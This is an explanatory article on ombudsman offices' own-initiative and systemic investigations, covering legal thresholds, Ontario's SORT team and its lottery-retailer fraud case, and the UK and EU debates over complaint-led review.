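# Own-initiative systemic investigations by ombudsman offices

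## What an own-initiative investigation is

An ombudsman is an independent official who examines how public bodies treat people and recommends remedies when a body has treated someone badly. Most of the work starts with a complaint, such as one about a refused benefit or an unanswered letter. Most ombudsmen may also open an inquiry without receiving a complaint. This is usually called an own-initiative investigation. Some offices use the power to look for failures that recur across many cases, including cases in which the people affected never complained. Offices differ a good deal over how much of their effort should go to this work, and they also define the terms differently.

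### The office and the ordinary complaint

The term "ombudsman" comes from an old Swedish word for a representative. Sweden created the first office in 1809 to help its parliament supervise the administration and the courts, according to the OECD's study of 94 offices, *The Role of Ombudsman Institutions in Open Government* (2018). From the beginning, Swedish ombudsmen opened inquiries both in response to complaints and on their own initiative, as Peter Tyndall, then Ireland's ombudsman, pointed out in the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Improving public services with systemic and own initiative investigations* (2016). The model reached North America and Oceania in the 1960s, and Latin America, Africa and Central and Eastern Europe mostly from 1990 onwards.

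Parliament appoints the ombudsman in 76% of the offices the OECD surveyed, and 83% of the offices report to parliament on their activities. Ontario is typical. Under the Government of Ontario's *Ombudsman Act* (1990), the ombudsman is an officer of the provincial legislature, which appoints them to a five-year term, may renew it once, and can remove them only for cause and by a two-thirds vote.

An ombudsman normally cannot order a public body to do anything. The Danish ombudsman, for example, may criticise an authority and recommend that it reopen a case, but cannot decide the case, according to the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *About the Ombudsman*. Public bodies are usually legally free to refuse a recommendation, so ombudsmen rely on publicity, persuasion and reports to parliament.

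An ombudsman looks for maladministration, meaning poor handling by a public body, such as delay, bias, ignored evidence or missing reasons. The charity Housing Rights, writing about Northern Ireland, lists failing to follow correct procedures, failing to tell people that they can appeal, and handling complaints badly. Maladministration need not be unlawful. For example, a council may be entitled to refuse a grant but take eleven months to do so and give no reasons. In Wales, the complainant must also believe that the fault caused harm, which the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales describes as hardship or injustice.

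In much of the UK, people with an ordinary complaint must first take it to the public body itself, as the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman noted in *The Art of the Ombudsman* (2021). If that fails, they can go to the ombudsman. In Ontario, a member of the legislature can also refer the complaint. Under section 16 of Denmark's *Ombudsman Act*, the ombudsman decides whether a complaint offers sufficient grounds for an investigation, and may close it without involving the authority if there is nothing to criticise. Otherwise the authority receives the complaint and must give its account. The ombudsman compares both accounts with the file and decides whether the complaint has merit. If it does, the office recommends a remedy, such as a fresh decision, an apology, a payment or a change of procedure. The Ontario Ombudsman (2017) emphasises this last stage, in which the office works with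 those involved to solve the problem.

Complaint-driven review starts only when an affected person complains, and it normally covers that person's case. What the office learns about a failure therefore depends on the complaint rate, which is the share of affected people who complain to the body that could investigate.

### Who starts the inquiry, and how far it reaches

Tyndall warned that people often confuse own-initiative investigations with systemic ones. An investigation is own-initiative if the office itself decided to begin it, and systemic if it looks into the cause of a failure that recurs across many cases, whatever prompted the investigation. The cause may lie in a procedure, a shortage of skills, bad management or the legislation. An investigation of one person's complaint can become systemic halfway through, when the investigator realises that the same thing must be happening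 to others.

An investigation's trigger and reach vary independently, giving the four combinations in the table below. The tenant example is invented but everyday. The Barbados example comes from Arlene Brock, a former ombudsman of Bermuda, in *Webinar on Systemic Investigation* (2021), and the two examples in the bottom row follow Tyndall.

| | One case | Many cases |
|---|---|---|
| **A complaint starts it** | A tenant complains that her council never told her she could appeal, and the ombudsman examines her file. | Barbados, 1999: people complain that landowners have blocked the paths to public beaches, and the ombudsman walks the coast to see where he can get through. |
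| **The office starts it** | A care worker with no authority to complain reports the treatment of one resident, and the ombudsman investigates without revealing who spoke up. | Ireland, 2014–15: the ombudsman notices how few health complaints arrive and examines how public hospitals handle them. |

An investigation can begin with a complaint and then extend beyond it. Tyndall described a health board that failed to tell cancer patients about follow-up appointments. Other boards used the same booking software, so their patients were also at risk, but nobody had complained about those boards. An ombudsman confined to complaints would have had to stop at the first board, but one with an own-initiative power could also investigate the others. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales can now use this power either to extend an investigation that began with a complaint or to start a stand-alone one.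 According to Brock, some ombudsmen elsewhere may open a systemic investigation only after someone has lodged a relevant complaint.

Brock also distinguishes systemic investigations from systemic recommendations. An ombudsman who has examined one pupil's case may recommend that the education department review its support for all pupils with special needs. The recommendation covers all these pupils, but the evidence for it comes from one case, so the department has to find out how common the problem is.

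Own-initiative investigations have different names around the world, including "own motion", "suo moto", "direct investigation" and "national inquiry". *Own Initiative Investigations* (2018), the International Ombudsman Institute's guide to good practice, applies "own initiative" to any fairly large investigation, particularly one with a systemic component, whether or not a complaint prompted it. The guide does not cover small inquiries, such as one into an isolated anonymous complaint. The Barbados beach inquiry could therefore count as "own initiative" if it were big enough, while the care-home inquiry would fall outside the guide. This definition suits a manual, since investigators plan a large inquiry in much the same way however it began. It is less useful for studying what ombudsmen find when nobody has complained, because a list of "own initiative" reports in this sense may contain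 many that complaints prompted.

### The legal threshold

Statutes differ in how much an ombudsman must already know or believe before starting an investigation. Section 14 of Ontario's *Ombudsman Act* allows the ombudsman to investigate on a complaint or "of the Ombudsman's own motion", and attaches no further test to those words. Denmark's wording is just as open. The ombudsman "may take up a matter for investigation on his own initiative" and may also carry out general investigations of how an authority processes its cases, so on the wording alone a hunch would be enough. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Own-initiative investigations* lists complaints, new legislation and media coverage as things that lead the office to consider an inquiry.

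Ireland's ombudsman has held the power since the office opened, more than thirty years before Tyndall wrote. It too has wide discretion over when to act, but it decided that it would usually take on only one large systemic investigation of this type a year.

Bermuda's statute, which Brock quotes, requires that an inquiry serve the public interest and that the ombudsman have "reasonable grounds" for opening it. This is a modest requirement, because the ombudsman needs grounds only for investigating, not for believing that a particular kind of fault exists. An institution's stature or a persistent public controversy may be enough.

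The rules in Wales are stricter. Under section 4 of the *Public Services Ombudsman (Wales) Act 2019*, before beginning an investigation the ombudsman must take into account the public interest and published criteria, consult whomever the ombudsman considers appropriate, and have a "reasonable suspicion" of systemic maladministration. In health and social care, a suspicion that professional judgement has caused systemic injustice is also enough. Northern Ireland's ombudsman likewise needs a reasonable suspicion of systemic maladministration and must publish criteria for using the power.

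One of Brock's own cases shows why the wording matters. Bermuda's capital wanted a developer for its waterfront, on a 262-year lease, and invited proposals through a four-by-six-inch newspaper advertisement that ran for three days. Media reports led the ombudsman to investigate, and the process turned out to have broken with the city's earlier practice. The case was plainly of public interest, but it concerned a single mishandled tender, so an ombudsman in Cardiff or Belfast would first have had to find a reason to call it systemic.

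A more basic objection to the Welsh and Northern Irish test is that it is circular, because an ombudsman must suspect a systemic failure before opening the inquiry that would show whether there is one. An office can meet the test when a failure has left traces in complaints, newspapers or a regulator's records, but not when nobody has noticed the failure. For example, an office might want to check a random sample of decisions to estimate the share of failures in all cases, simply to see whether anything was wrong, but it would have no suspicion to put forward. The Ombudsman Association argues for a much freer office, with a primary duty to the public interest, own-initiative power and the liberty to change its priorities as circumstances require. That argument concerns the design of the whole office rather than two words in a statute, but a test that requires suspicion first would suit such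 an office poorly.

It is harder to say how much the objection matters in practice. Suspicion is much less than proof, and it need not come from complaints. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales lists other public bodies, regulators, charities, published data, the media, whistleblowers and anonymous complainants among its sources. The ombudsman may also take any action that would help in deciding whether to begin an investigation, which allows for a preliminary look. Section 4 does not settle whether a public body would have to open its files at that stage.

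A recent use of the Welsh power gives the critics some support. In November 2025 the office opened a public consultation, heard from tenants, landlords, councils and advice organisations, concluded that the legal criteria were met, and proposed to investigate two housing associations over damp and mould, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Public Services Ombudsman for Wales to investigate two housing associations*. The office said its casework and recent investigations had found delays and inconsistent responses to tenants' reports. This is only one instance, but the office's suspicion rested at least partly on complaints it had already handled, even though the power allows it to act without any.

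Ombudsman offices have a test mainly because their resources are scarce and other regulators may be better placed to act. The International Ombudsman Institute calls these investigations very resource-intensive and insists that they should never detract from remedying individual complaints. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Own Initiative Investigations* (2023) describes a power "used sparingly" and commits the office to passing concerns to other regulators where they are more suitable. A test also protects the body under examination, which can ask what the suspicion is and, in Wales, comment on the proposal before the inquiry starts.

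These are good reasons for choosing carefully, but weaker reasons for writing "systemic maladministration" into the law, since offices without such a clause choose carefully anyway. Ireland's limit of one large inquiry a year is set by policy, and any office could adopt the checklist in the Institute's guide, which covers how many people are affected, how likely another body is to investigate, and how likely the investigation is to produce significant recommendations. A lack of money and staff probably limits most offices more than the statute does.

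### How many offices hold the power

The usual figures come from two surveys. Tyndall's office ran the earlier one in 2014 for the European branch of the International Ombudsman Institute (IOI). Of the 28 European offices that replied, 20 (71%) had the power to undertake own-initiative investigations, according to the IOI's *Survey of IOI members*.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman surveyed the Institute's members around the world in June 2020. Replies came from 53 offices in 37 countries, about 24% of the membership. One arrived too late for the analysis. Of the other 52 offices, 45 (87%) could formally open inquiries on their own initiative. Most of those without the power were in the UK, including the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman itself, which the Institute for Government's *Now is the time for the Government to empower the Ombudsman* describes as unable to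 act without a referral.

The difference between 71% and 87% is not evidence of growth, because the surveys covered different parts of the world and the offices in both chose whether to answer. In 2021 Brock gave the later figure as the share of ombudsmen in general, although three quarters of the Institute's members had not replied. Still, most ombudsmen probably have the power. The academic Brian Thompson, in evidence to the Northern Ireland Assembly, welcomed the new power there as "catching up" with Ireland and the great majority of European ombudsmen. In the 2020 survey, 50 of the 52 offices agreed that every ombudsman should have the power, and the other two had no strong view.

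Offices that have the power to investigate on their own initiative differ widely in how often they use it. Among the offices in the 2014 survey that kept count, the number of own-initiative investigations in a single year ranged from 0 to 551, and most reported between 20 and 40. The office that reported 551 must have been counting many inquiries much smaller than the Irish hospital investigation, which took three people, none of them full-time, most of a year.

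## How a systemic investigation is carried out: the Ontario model

Investigating a recurring failure takes more planning than examining one complaint, where the ombudsman has a complainant, a file and two accounts to compare. A systemic investigation may involve thousands of files, no obvious witness, and a public body that denies having a problem. The International Ombudsman Institute set out the usual stages in its 2018 guide. By then Ontario's ombudsman had been running such investigations with a dedicated team for 13 years. The record of one of them, about lottery ticket sellers, is detailed enough to follow the case from the first complaint to the reforms.

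### From topic to follow-up

An office begins by assessing the topic. Media reports are the most common source of ideas. The Institute's checklist covers whether the law clearly allows the inquiry and whether the public body would fix the problem without it. The Institute's rule of thumb is "big enough to matter, small enough to win". The office should decide quickly whether to investigate, because these problems tend to get worse with time.

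Next the investigators define the scope of the investigation in writing. Their plan covers the laws and standards that apply, who holds the evidence, the order in which to gather it, what might go wrong, how many staff they need and when they should finish. The Institute warns about "scope creep", in which an investigation expands because the office defined its subject loosely or new issues turned up. For example, investigators looking into late disability payments might discover that the ministry also loses medical records. Adding the lost records may be easy, but it takes more staff or time, and delay leaves the original problem unsolved. The Institute usually advises setting the new issue aside until the first investigation is over, unless there are compelling reasons not to.

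The office then notifies the head of the public body in writing, giving the legal basis, reason and scope of the investigation. It may ask for a briefing on how the body works, and for a liaison officer who knows the subject. A liaison officer can end up controlling what the investigators see, so the ombudsman should reserve the right to contact anyone directly.

The office decides separately whether to announce the investigation to the public. An announcement can bring forward witnesses and whistleblowers. In Ireland's hospital investigation, the ombudsman used an online form to invite accounts from people who had never complained to the office. But an announcement can also set off a surge of complaints, and it creates expectations about timing. The office also has to be honest about how much confidentiality it can offer an employee who speaks up.

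Collecting files and data can be the largest task. One investigation in British Columbia, which the legislature had referred to the ombudsperson, gathered 4.7 million files. Investigators have to decide whether to read the documents before interviewing anyone, and whom to interview first. The Institute would give priority to policy makers, decision makers and the people directly affected. Offices used to working on paper may have to train their staff to interview. The Institute tells planners to consider "random audits" but does not specify how to do them. This omission matters because an office that wants a random sample has to plan for it before asking for the files.

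The investigators give the public body a chance to consider the draft report. They check every fact, remove any they cannot confirm, and adjust the findings to match. Recommendations follow from the findings, and the office then decides how prominently to publish. A press conference makes most sense when the subject matters to many people or when the body has rejected the recommendations. Afterwards the office needs to know how people with the same problem can obtain the remedy, and should normally settle this with the body. It may also need to check later whether the body did what it promised.

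### The Special Ombudsman Response Team

Ontario's office adopted its version of this method in 2005, after it was nearly abolished. That March, according to Marin (2009), in *Leveraging Moral Suasion Through SORT Investigations*, senior civil servants advised the provincial government to abolish the office to save money. It had worked almost entirely on individual complaints, out of public view, and the civil servants did not expect anyone to miss it. André Marin, a former military ombudsman, became Ontario's ombudsman that year. In April he created the Special Ombudsman Response Team, or SORT, to investigate contentious systemic issues with disputed facts.

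SORT's investigators record in-person interviews with witnesses, obtain the government's documents, look at how other places handle the same problem, and work to short deadlines. An early investigation, which took less than 40 days, examined Ontario's testing of newborn babies. The province was testing for only two preventable disorders and later raised the number to 29. After each report, the team requires progress reports from the public body and investigates again to check them.

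Most ombudsman offices assign large investigations to caseworkers who also handle a normal caseload of complaints. A dedicated team makes it easier to know how many investigations the office can manage in a year, but it could lose touch with the complaints that reveal wider problems. In Ontario, SORT works closely with the staff who resolve individual complaints. The team listed in the lottery report had a director, a lead investigator, six other investigators, three lawyers and three "early resolution officers". SORT also runs a training course, "Sharpening Your Teeth", which more than 150 ombudsmen and investigators from around the world had taken by 2009.

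Marin created the team because he had come to distrust what he called shuttle diplomacy, in which an ombudsman privately telephones and writes to officials until both sides accept a compromise. This depends on good faith, because an unwilling official faces no outside pressure to help. It works badly when the two sides disagree about the facts, since the ombudsman has no sound basis for preferring either account. It rarely gets the government to act on an issue it had not already planned to address. Marin also thought that it leads the ombudsman to drift towards easy cases and become invisible to the public. Any office can remark on a trend in its complaints, but such remarks carry less weight than a conclusion from carefully gathered evidence.

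The point about disputed facts is the most persuasive of these. The point about visibility is partly about the office's own survival, as Marin acknowledged. SORT also still settled some cases privately. The Ombudsman of Ontario's *SORT Investigations* lists 18 investigations completed by mid-2009. Six ended without a published report of their own, five of them because the authorities had resolved the matter. The prospect of a public report may well have encouraged those settlements.

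Marin's successor, Paul Dubé, described the work more gently in the Ombudsman of Ontario's March 2026 report. He wrote that the aim is to solve problems that many staff of public bodies would also like to see fixed, not to "name, blame and shame" those bodies. In ten years the office handled more than 30,000 complaints and inquiries about municipalities, and only six led to an investigation. The office still resolves nearly all cases informally.

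### "A Game of Trust": one customer's complaint

In October 2006 SORT began to investigate the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation, the provincial agency that sells lottery tickets through about 11,000 independent shops. The team had already completed nine investigations, but this was the first that Marin opened on his own motion. It still arose from a complaint, which a customer, Bob Edmonds, had made to the corporation five years earlier.

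Marin (2007) reconstructed the events in *A Game of Trust*. In July 2001 Edmonds, who was 78, took his tickets to a village shop to have them checked. The terminal played its winning jingle twice, but the clerk gave him only one prize, a free ticket. She kept the other winning ticket and went with her husband to claim its $250,000 prize. She could not say where or when she had bought it, even after staff at the corporation's prize office hinted at the right town. The couple then persuaded Edmonds to hand over some old tickets, and she produced one with the right numbers. The corporation paid her in August, and Edmonds found out from the local newspaper.

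By January 2002, officials were writing to each other that Edmonds's facts were accurate. That same month, one of the corporation's lawyers told him that the corporation was not responsible for what the retailer might have done. The police charged the couple, who later paid Edmonds $150,000, and the prosecution stopped. The corporation fought his lawsuit for three years, spent $429,600 on lawyers, and settled in March 2005 for $200,000 on condition that he keep quiet.

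Edmonds's file showed how a retailer could steal a prize and how prize-office staff could unintentionally help, but not how often this happened. An earlier lawsuit did not show this either. Paul Rutherford had shared a winning ticket with a retailer and then learned that she had claimed the whole prize of more than $400,000. The court found the corporation negligent in that case ten days before Edmonds lost his ticket. The corporation still described the Edmonds case as an isolated incident, and nobody could refute this from his file alone.

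### Counting the winners

Journalists at *The Fifth Estate*, an investigative programme of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), set out to test that description. As The Fifth Estate's *Luck of the Draw* (2006) explains, they used freedom-of-information requests to ask how many "insiders" had won. The lottery corporation's definition of insiders included its own staff and ticket sellers. Of the 5,713 prizes of $50,000 or more won from 1999 to July 2006, insiders had won 214, worth about $100 million.

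The journalists gave the data to Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto. Some of the insiders worked for the corporation, and many of the forms that would have identified them were missing. *Analysis of Insider Ontario Lottery Wins* (Rosenthal, 2006) therefore estimates the number of wins by retailers from the known cases. Of the 158 winners whose status he knew, 148 owned or worked in shops that sold tickets. Applying the same proportion to all 214 gives about 200 wins by retailers.

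Whether 200 is too many depends on how many tickets retailers buy. If nobody cheats, their share of the prizes should roughly match their share of the spending. In a CBC survey of 200 shops, retailers spent up to 1.5 times as much on tickets as the average adult. Ontario had about 8.9 million adults, and an official of the corporation had testified that there were 50,000 or 60,000 retailers. Taking the higher number, the expected number of wins is

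5,713 × (60,000 × 1.5) ÷ 8,900,000 ≈ 57.

Retailers had won about three and a half times as many. To find the chance that luck alone would produce this result, Rosenthal used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs when it has many opportunities. He repeated the calculation under other assumptions, including some that favoured the corporation.

| Number of retailers | Their spending, relative to the average adult | Expected major wins | Chance of 200 or more by luck |
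|---|---|---|---|
| 36,050 (estimate from the CBC survey) | 1.5 times | 35 | under 1 in 10⁸¹ |
| 60,000 (the official's testimony) | 1.5 times | 57 | under 1 in 10⁴⁸ |
| 101,000 (the corporation's count of current retailers) | 1.9 times | 123 | under 1 in 7 billion |
| 140,217 (the corporation's count, including people who had left) | 1.5 times | 134 | under 1 in 20 million |
| 101,000 | 2.6 times, if retailers under-report spending as much as the public does | 171 | about 1 in 67 |

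Rosenthal (2014) returned to the case in *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal* and noted that the figure of 1.9 came from the corporation's own survey. The table shows how much the result depends on two numbers that nobody had recorded. The probability that made the headlines, one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion, holds only if there were no more than about 60,000 retailers.

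The corporation's experts disputed these assumptions, arguing that retailers might prefer games with better odds and know more about which prizes remained. The corporation's survey also found, before the researchers adjusted for the mix of owners, managers and employees, that retailers spent 2.8 times as much as other people. Combining this figure with the count of 140,217 raises the expected number of wins to about 250 and eliminates the excess. The combination is questionable because the count includes about 39,000 people who had already left their jobs, but it shows that the statistics alone could not settle the matter conclusively.

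Two comparisons within the data make an innocent explanation harder to believe. Rosenthal expected the corporation's employees to win between four and five major prizes, and they won about five. Only about a fifth of retailers worked at independent convenience stores, but people who worked at convenience stores accounted for 101 of the 190 identified insider wins. Keen players may be more common in such stores, but they would have to be far more common to explain the difference.

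Marin's office hired its own statistician, who agreed that the data were unreliable but thought that this kind of calculation could be a useful warning to the corporation to guard against fraud. Comparing thousands of prizes cannot show whether any particular ticket was stolen, but it gave the ombudsman a reason to look for stolen tickets in the files.

### What the investigators found in the files

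Marin opened the investigation on 26 October 2006, the day after the broadcast, and announced it publicly. He limited it to two questions: how the corporation protected the public from theft and fraud, and how it responded to complaints about them. The same day, the corporation released Edmonds from his promise of silence. More than 400 people complained to the ombudsman after the announcement. The team interviewed Edmonds and 25 other complainants, formally interviewed 28 of the corporation's staff, spoke to seven more by telephone, and went through more than 53 boxes of documents.

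A new issue soon arose, of the kind the International Ombudsman Institute would later warn about. In November *The Fifth Estate* reported that in 2003 a geostatistician, Mohan Srivastava, had worked out how to pick winning tickets in one scratch-card game with 95% accuracy from the numbers visible before scratching. The team interviewed him and added the issue to its investigation because retailers handle large numbers of tickets and could exploit such a flaw. It did not audit the design of every game.

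The documents showed that the corporation's security staff had already noticed a pattern of suspicious claims by retailers or their relatives, identifying five in 2003 and 2004. One retailer confessed to the police that he had found the ticket, and the corporation traced its owner. It paid the other four claims. The largest prize, $12.5 million, went to a woman who had signed a statement that she had no brother, though her brother managed the shop that had issued the ticket.

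In all four paid claims, the winning ticket had itself been a free ticket, the lottery's smallest prize, and so had Edmonds's stolen ticket. None of the five claimants could properly explain where the original ticket came from. One such claimant may simply have a poor memory, but the five files read together suggest that retailers were keeping customers' free tickets. One official had made this connection in September 2004, when he wrote that the $12.5 million claim might be part of a systematic practice at that shop. He also raised the matter with the chief executive, who replied, "Sometimes you hold your nose."

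The corporation paid these four prizes about a year after the draws, once the tickets had expired. According to The Fifth Estate's *Twice Lucky*, nobody else had come forward for the $12.5 million prize in that time. This is what one would expect if the true winner believed the ticket had lost. Edmonds had heard two jingles, played regular numbers and read about his friends' win in the paper. A customer without those clues would not have known to complain.

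After these cases, in August 2004, the corporation stopped most investigations of insider wins. Its investigations department looked into two of the 31 such wins in the 2005–06 financial year, although internal auditors reviewed the paperwork. A manager then proposed to stop treating retailers as insiders, partly because the corporation had never refused an insider's claim. The change was due in May 2006, but senior officials postponed it after the journalists began asking questions. Just before the broadcast, the corporation assured the public on its website that it investigated every major retailer win.

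The investigators also read the records of 722 complaints that customers had made to the corporation since 2001 about retailer fraud and related problems. The staff who answered these calls also supported retailers and promoted sales, and they often told callers to take the matter up with the retailer. The corporation had no system for counting complaints against each retailer or for matching customers' files with retailers' files. One clerk noticed that a complaint was the third of its kind against the same retailer and passed it to a sales representative, but nobody recorded what happened next.

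Better handling of complaints might have caught more thieves, but perhaps not many. After the broadcast, the corporation's investigators received 591 fraud complaints and found only two that pointed to fraud, both over small sums. Fraud may have been rarer than the statistics suggested, or customers may have had too little evidence to prove it. Both could be true, and the complaints alone are not enough to tell.

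According to its 2026 report, Dubé's office rarely uncovers problems that public bodies do not already know about. At the lottery corporation, security staff knew about the suspicious claims, lawyers knew about the Rutherford judgment, and the call centre knew about the complaints. The investigators put this knowledge together and published it.

### Testing the report and what changed

Before publishing, Marin took his findings to the responsible minister and to the corporation's chief executive, Duncan Brown. The corporation sent a point-by-point response on 15 March 2007, eleven days before publication, and Marin printed it with the report. Brown found the report painful to read but accurate and fair. He left his job shortly before it came out. Convenience Store News' *Canadian Lottery in Trouble* reported that he had resigned, while Rosenthal wrote that the government had fired him.

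Marin found the corporation's conduct "unreasonable and wrong" and made 23 recommendations. Most importantly, he asked the government to move the policing of retailers to an independent regulator, because the corporation could not easily discipline the retailers its sales depended on. The regulator would check retailers' backgrounds and send undercover customers to test their honesty. Marin also recommended that the corporation keep statistics on insider wins, record complaints by retailer, and stop giving claimants hints. The statistics and complaint records would let the corporation make the comparisons that journalists and investigators had made.

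The government and the corporation accepted all of Marin's recommendations. The province's gambling regulator took over lottery oversight, and retailers had to register and undergo background checks. The corporation had already announced several other reforms in November 2006, months before Marin reported, largely because of the broadcast. These included machines on which customers could check their own tickets and investigations of every retailer win of $10,000 or more.

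One of the November reforms required retailers to ask customers to sign their tickets. The corporation tested this by sending a marketing company to 1,949 shops in December and early January, and in 78% of them nobody asked for a signature. A handful of complaints could not have produced that figure, since most customers would not think to complain about this.

The day after Marin's report, the minister ordered the police to investigate the $12.5 million prize and other insider wins. The scandal spread to other provinces and led to criminal charges, jail sentences and payouts of more than $20 million, according to Rosenthal. Marin thought in 2009 that the corporation's culture had changed completely, but Smith (2022), a Canadian gambling researcher, doubts that it changed much.

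Marin also reported in 2009 that a new audit had put insiders' winnings at nearly $200 million over 13 years. This was twice the corporation's earlier estimate of $100 million, mostly because that estimate covered about seven and a half years. The yearly average rose only from about $13 million to $15 million. Both totals include honest wins, and Marin acknowledged that the amount retailers had stolen was still unclear.

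## The case for letting complaints lead

The lottery case shows how much a single complainant can know. Bob Edmonds could describe the visit on which he lost his ticket, a detail that no count of retailers' wins could have supplied. Some people conclude that an ombudsman's investigations should be based on complaints. They also distrust letting an official with strong powers choose the subject. This view shaped the 1967 British law under which the ombudsman for UK government departments still works.

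### What a complaint contributes

A complaint may contain information that the public body's own records lack. Suppose a benefits office loses a woman's medical certificate and then refuses her claim for lack of evidence. Her file contains a claim and a refusal letter but no certificate, so the decision would look correct to an auditor. Only she knows that she posted the certificate. Reading 500 more files might reveal a suspicious number of missing certificates, but not which claimants had sent one.

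The complainant also wants an answer. Fergusson (2026), in *Could public sector ombudsman services prevent systemic public sector failures*, described public ombudsmen's work as focused on a single question: "has this person been failed?" An own-initiative inquiry usually examines how a public body treats people in general. It can improve procedures for future applicants but do nothing for people harmed by the old ones, unless the office also arranges a way for them to claim a remedy.

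The legal scholar Mary Seneviratne called these two views of the job "redress", which means settling individual complaints, and "control", which means overseeing the system as a whole. Public Law for Everyone's *Ombudsman reform* points out that the two can support each other, because experience of individual failures helps an office diagnose a general one. A defender of complaint-driven review can therefore accept that ombudsmen should look for recurring failures, while insisting that they look in their own casework. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that the law lets an ombudsman address systemic problems when an investigation brings them to light, "but not otherwise".

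The same witness said that inspection is a job for regulators. Inspectors can visit a hospital or a care home without waiting for a complaint, and they have specialist staff and published standards. An ombudsman who opens a general inquiry into the same hospital may repeat the inspectors' work or give its managers conflicting instructions. This objection is strongest where a competent regulator already exists. It was weak in the lottery case, because no independent regulator was then policing the retailers.

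The ombudsman's powers are another reason to let complaints lead. The UK's ombudsman can obtain documents and question witnesses with the same authority as the High Court. If an official with these powers can also choose any subject, the body under investigation can reasonably ask why it was singled out. A complaint provides a reason that does not depend on the ombudsman's opinions. Gordon (2014), in *Better to Serve the Public*, a review of England's public ombudsmen for the government, suggested that earlier reluctance to grant an own-initiative power might have reflected concern that a single office holder could use it without adequate checks.

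Relying on complaints may also keep the office away from policy. Richard Crossman, the minister who introduced the 1967 law, told the House of Commons that maladministration did not extend to policy, which was a matter for Parliament. One person's case is usually about something that officials did or failed to do. A broad subject such as homelessness also involves budgets, housing supply and legislation, and an ombudsman who investigates it may end up recommending what politicians should spend. Relying on complaints does not remove this risk. The parliamentary witness noted that an ombudsman handling cases sometimes traces a failing to government guidance or to the unintended effects of legislation, and then tells the government.

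An ombudsman who waits for complaints still chooses what to investigate. Ontario's office investigates very few of the complaints it receives about municipalities, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve it. The choice is confined to subjects that somebody has raised. This limits the ombudsman's discretion, but it also excludes failures whose victims do not know about them or are afraid to complain.

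### The Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967

The UK built the complaint-led view into law more firmly than most countries. Section 5 of the *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967*, as of July 2026, lets the ombudsman investigate a government department only after a member of the public complains in writing that they have suffered injustice because of maladministration. In most cases, the complaint must go to a member of parliament (MP), who passes it to the ombudsman with the complainant's consent and asks for an investigation. The ombudsman should normally not investigate a matter that the complainant could take to a court or tribunal.

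Section 5 also gives the ombudsman discretion over whether to "initiate, continue or discontinue" an investigation. This discretion is subject to the earlier parts of the section, including the requirement for a complaint. The ombudsman can therefore decline a complaint, but the word "initiate" does not confer a power to investigate without one.

Since 29 January 2025, people complaining about their experience as victims of crime have been able to write directly to the ombudsman, an exception to the usual route through an MP. The ombudsman still needs a complaint to investigate. The "MP filter", as critics call it, is therefore separate from the ban on own-initiative investigations. Parliament could abolish the filter without giving the ombudsman power to start an inquiry.

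The office also changed its name on 1 October 2026, from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman to the Public Service Ombudsman. The Act calls the ombudsman the Parliamentary Commissioner for Administration. According to the Public Service Ombudsman's *A new name for a new chapter* (2026), the word "Parliamentary" had led people to think that the office investigated MPs. Its legal powers have not changed, and it still handles complaints about the National Health Service (NHS) in England and more than 300 government departments and other public bodies. Patients complaining about the NHS do not need to go through an MP.

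When Crossman opened the Commons debate in October 1966, he rejected the idea that the government was forcing Sweden's ombudsman into the British constitution (Hansard, 1966). The 1967 office was meant to help Parliament hold the government to account, and routing complaints through MPs tied it to that work. The government also feared that complaints would overwhelm the ombudsman if people could submit them directly.

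The second reason has not held up well. According to Public Law for Everyone, many MPs pass on most or all of the complaints they receive, including some that have no merit or fall outside the ombudsman's remit. The report that first proposed the office envisaged direct access after five years, but the government of the time rejected a trial period, and the filter stayed. Gordon found that the overwhelming majority of people and organisations who commented on the filter wanted it removed. Its defenders can fairly say that MPs notice trends in their constituents' complaints, but people could still ask an MP for help if the law did not require it.

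The ban on own-initiative investigations has had better arguments in its favour, and it survived a serious attempt at reform. Gordon recommended lifting it as part of a plan to merge England's public ombudsmen into one office. As safeguards, he proposed that the ombudsman publish a general approach, record the reasons for each investigation, explain why no other body was better placed to act, and notify the organisation concerned. The new office's board would have to approve each proposal after considering the organisation's views, and Parliament would receive a report of the case the ombudsman had made.

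Gordon also argued that own-initiative investigations need not crowd out complaints, because they made up only 3% of the European Ombudsman's caseload and 1% of the Swedish ombudsman's. These are shares of cases rather than staff time, but they suggest that the power had not turned either office away from complaints.

The government consulted the public in 2015 and received 95 answers to its question about investigative powers. Some respondents wrote that an own-initiative power would help when vulnerable people were unable or reluctant to complain. Others thought the existing powers were sufficient, or feared that the ombudsman would duplicate regulators' work and add confusion to "an already complex landscape". The Cabinet Office's *A Public Service Ombudsman* (2015) sided with the second group, saying that the power could detract from the ombudsman's role in "putting things right for the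 individual citizen".

The Cabinet Office proposed a compromise in which an ombudsman investigating one person's complaint could widen the investigation if similar maladministration might have caused injustice elsewhere. This would have covered the cancer patients whose health boards shared booking software, since a patient at one board had complained, but not a failure that nobody had complained about. The compromise keeps the main benefits of a complaint, including a witness and an outside reason to investigate, and it may be the best position for anyone convinced by the case against own-initiative investigations. The planned merger did not happen, and the 1967 Act still contains no such power.

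According to the Senedd, the Welsh legislative committee that considered the question did, by contrast, support an own-initiative power, provided the ombudsman had sufficient evidence and consulted those affected. These conditions resemble the ones now in Welsh law, and they address the worry about an unchecked official.

### The objection to "strategic" inquiries in the European Union

The European Union's treaties let the European Ombudsman investigate, on its own initiative, maladministration in EU institutions such as the European Commission, but people disagree about how far this power extends. After taking office in 2013, Emily O'Reilly began devoting part of her staff's time to what she called strategic inquiries into systemic problems in the EU administration. Torsten Stein, a law professor, argued in *A Supervisory Agency of Its Own Making* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) that she had no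 authority to do so.

Stein's legal argument starts from the principle that EU institutions have only the powers that the treaties give them. Article 228 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union empowers the ombudsman to receive complaints "concerning instances of maladministration". It then provides that the ombudsman, "in accordance with his duties", shall conduct inquiries either on the basis of complaints or on his own initiative. Stein argues that own-initiative inquiries must therefore serve the duties the article has already described, which concern instances of maladministration. In his view, those duties do not include investigating wider systemic issues, and a decision of the European Parliament could not add a power that the treaty had left out.

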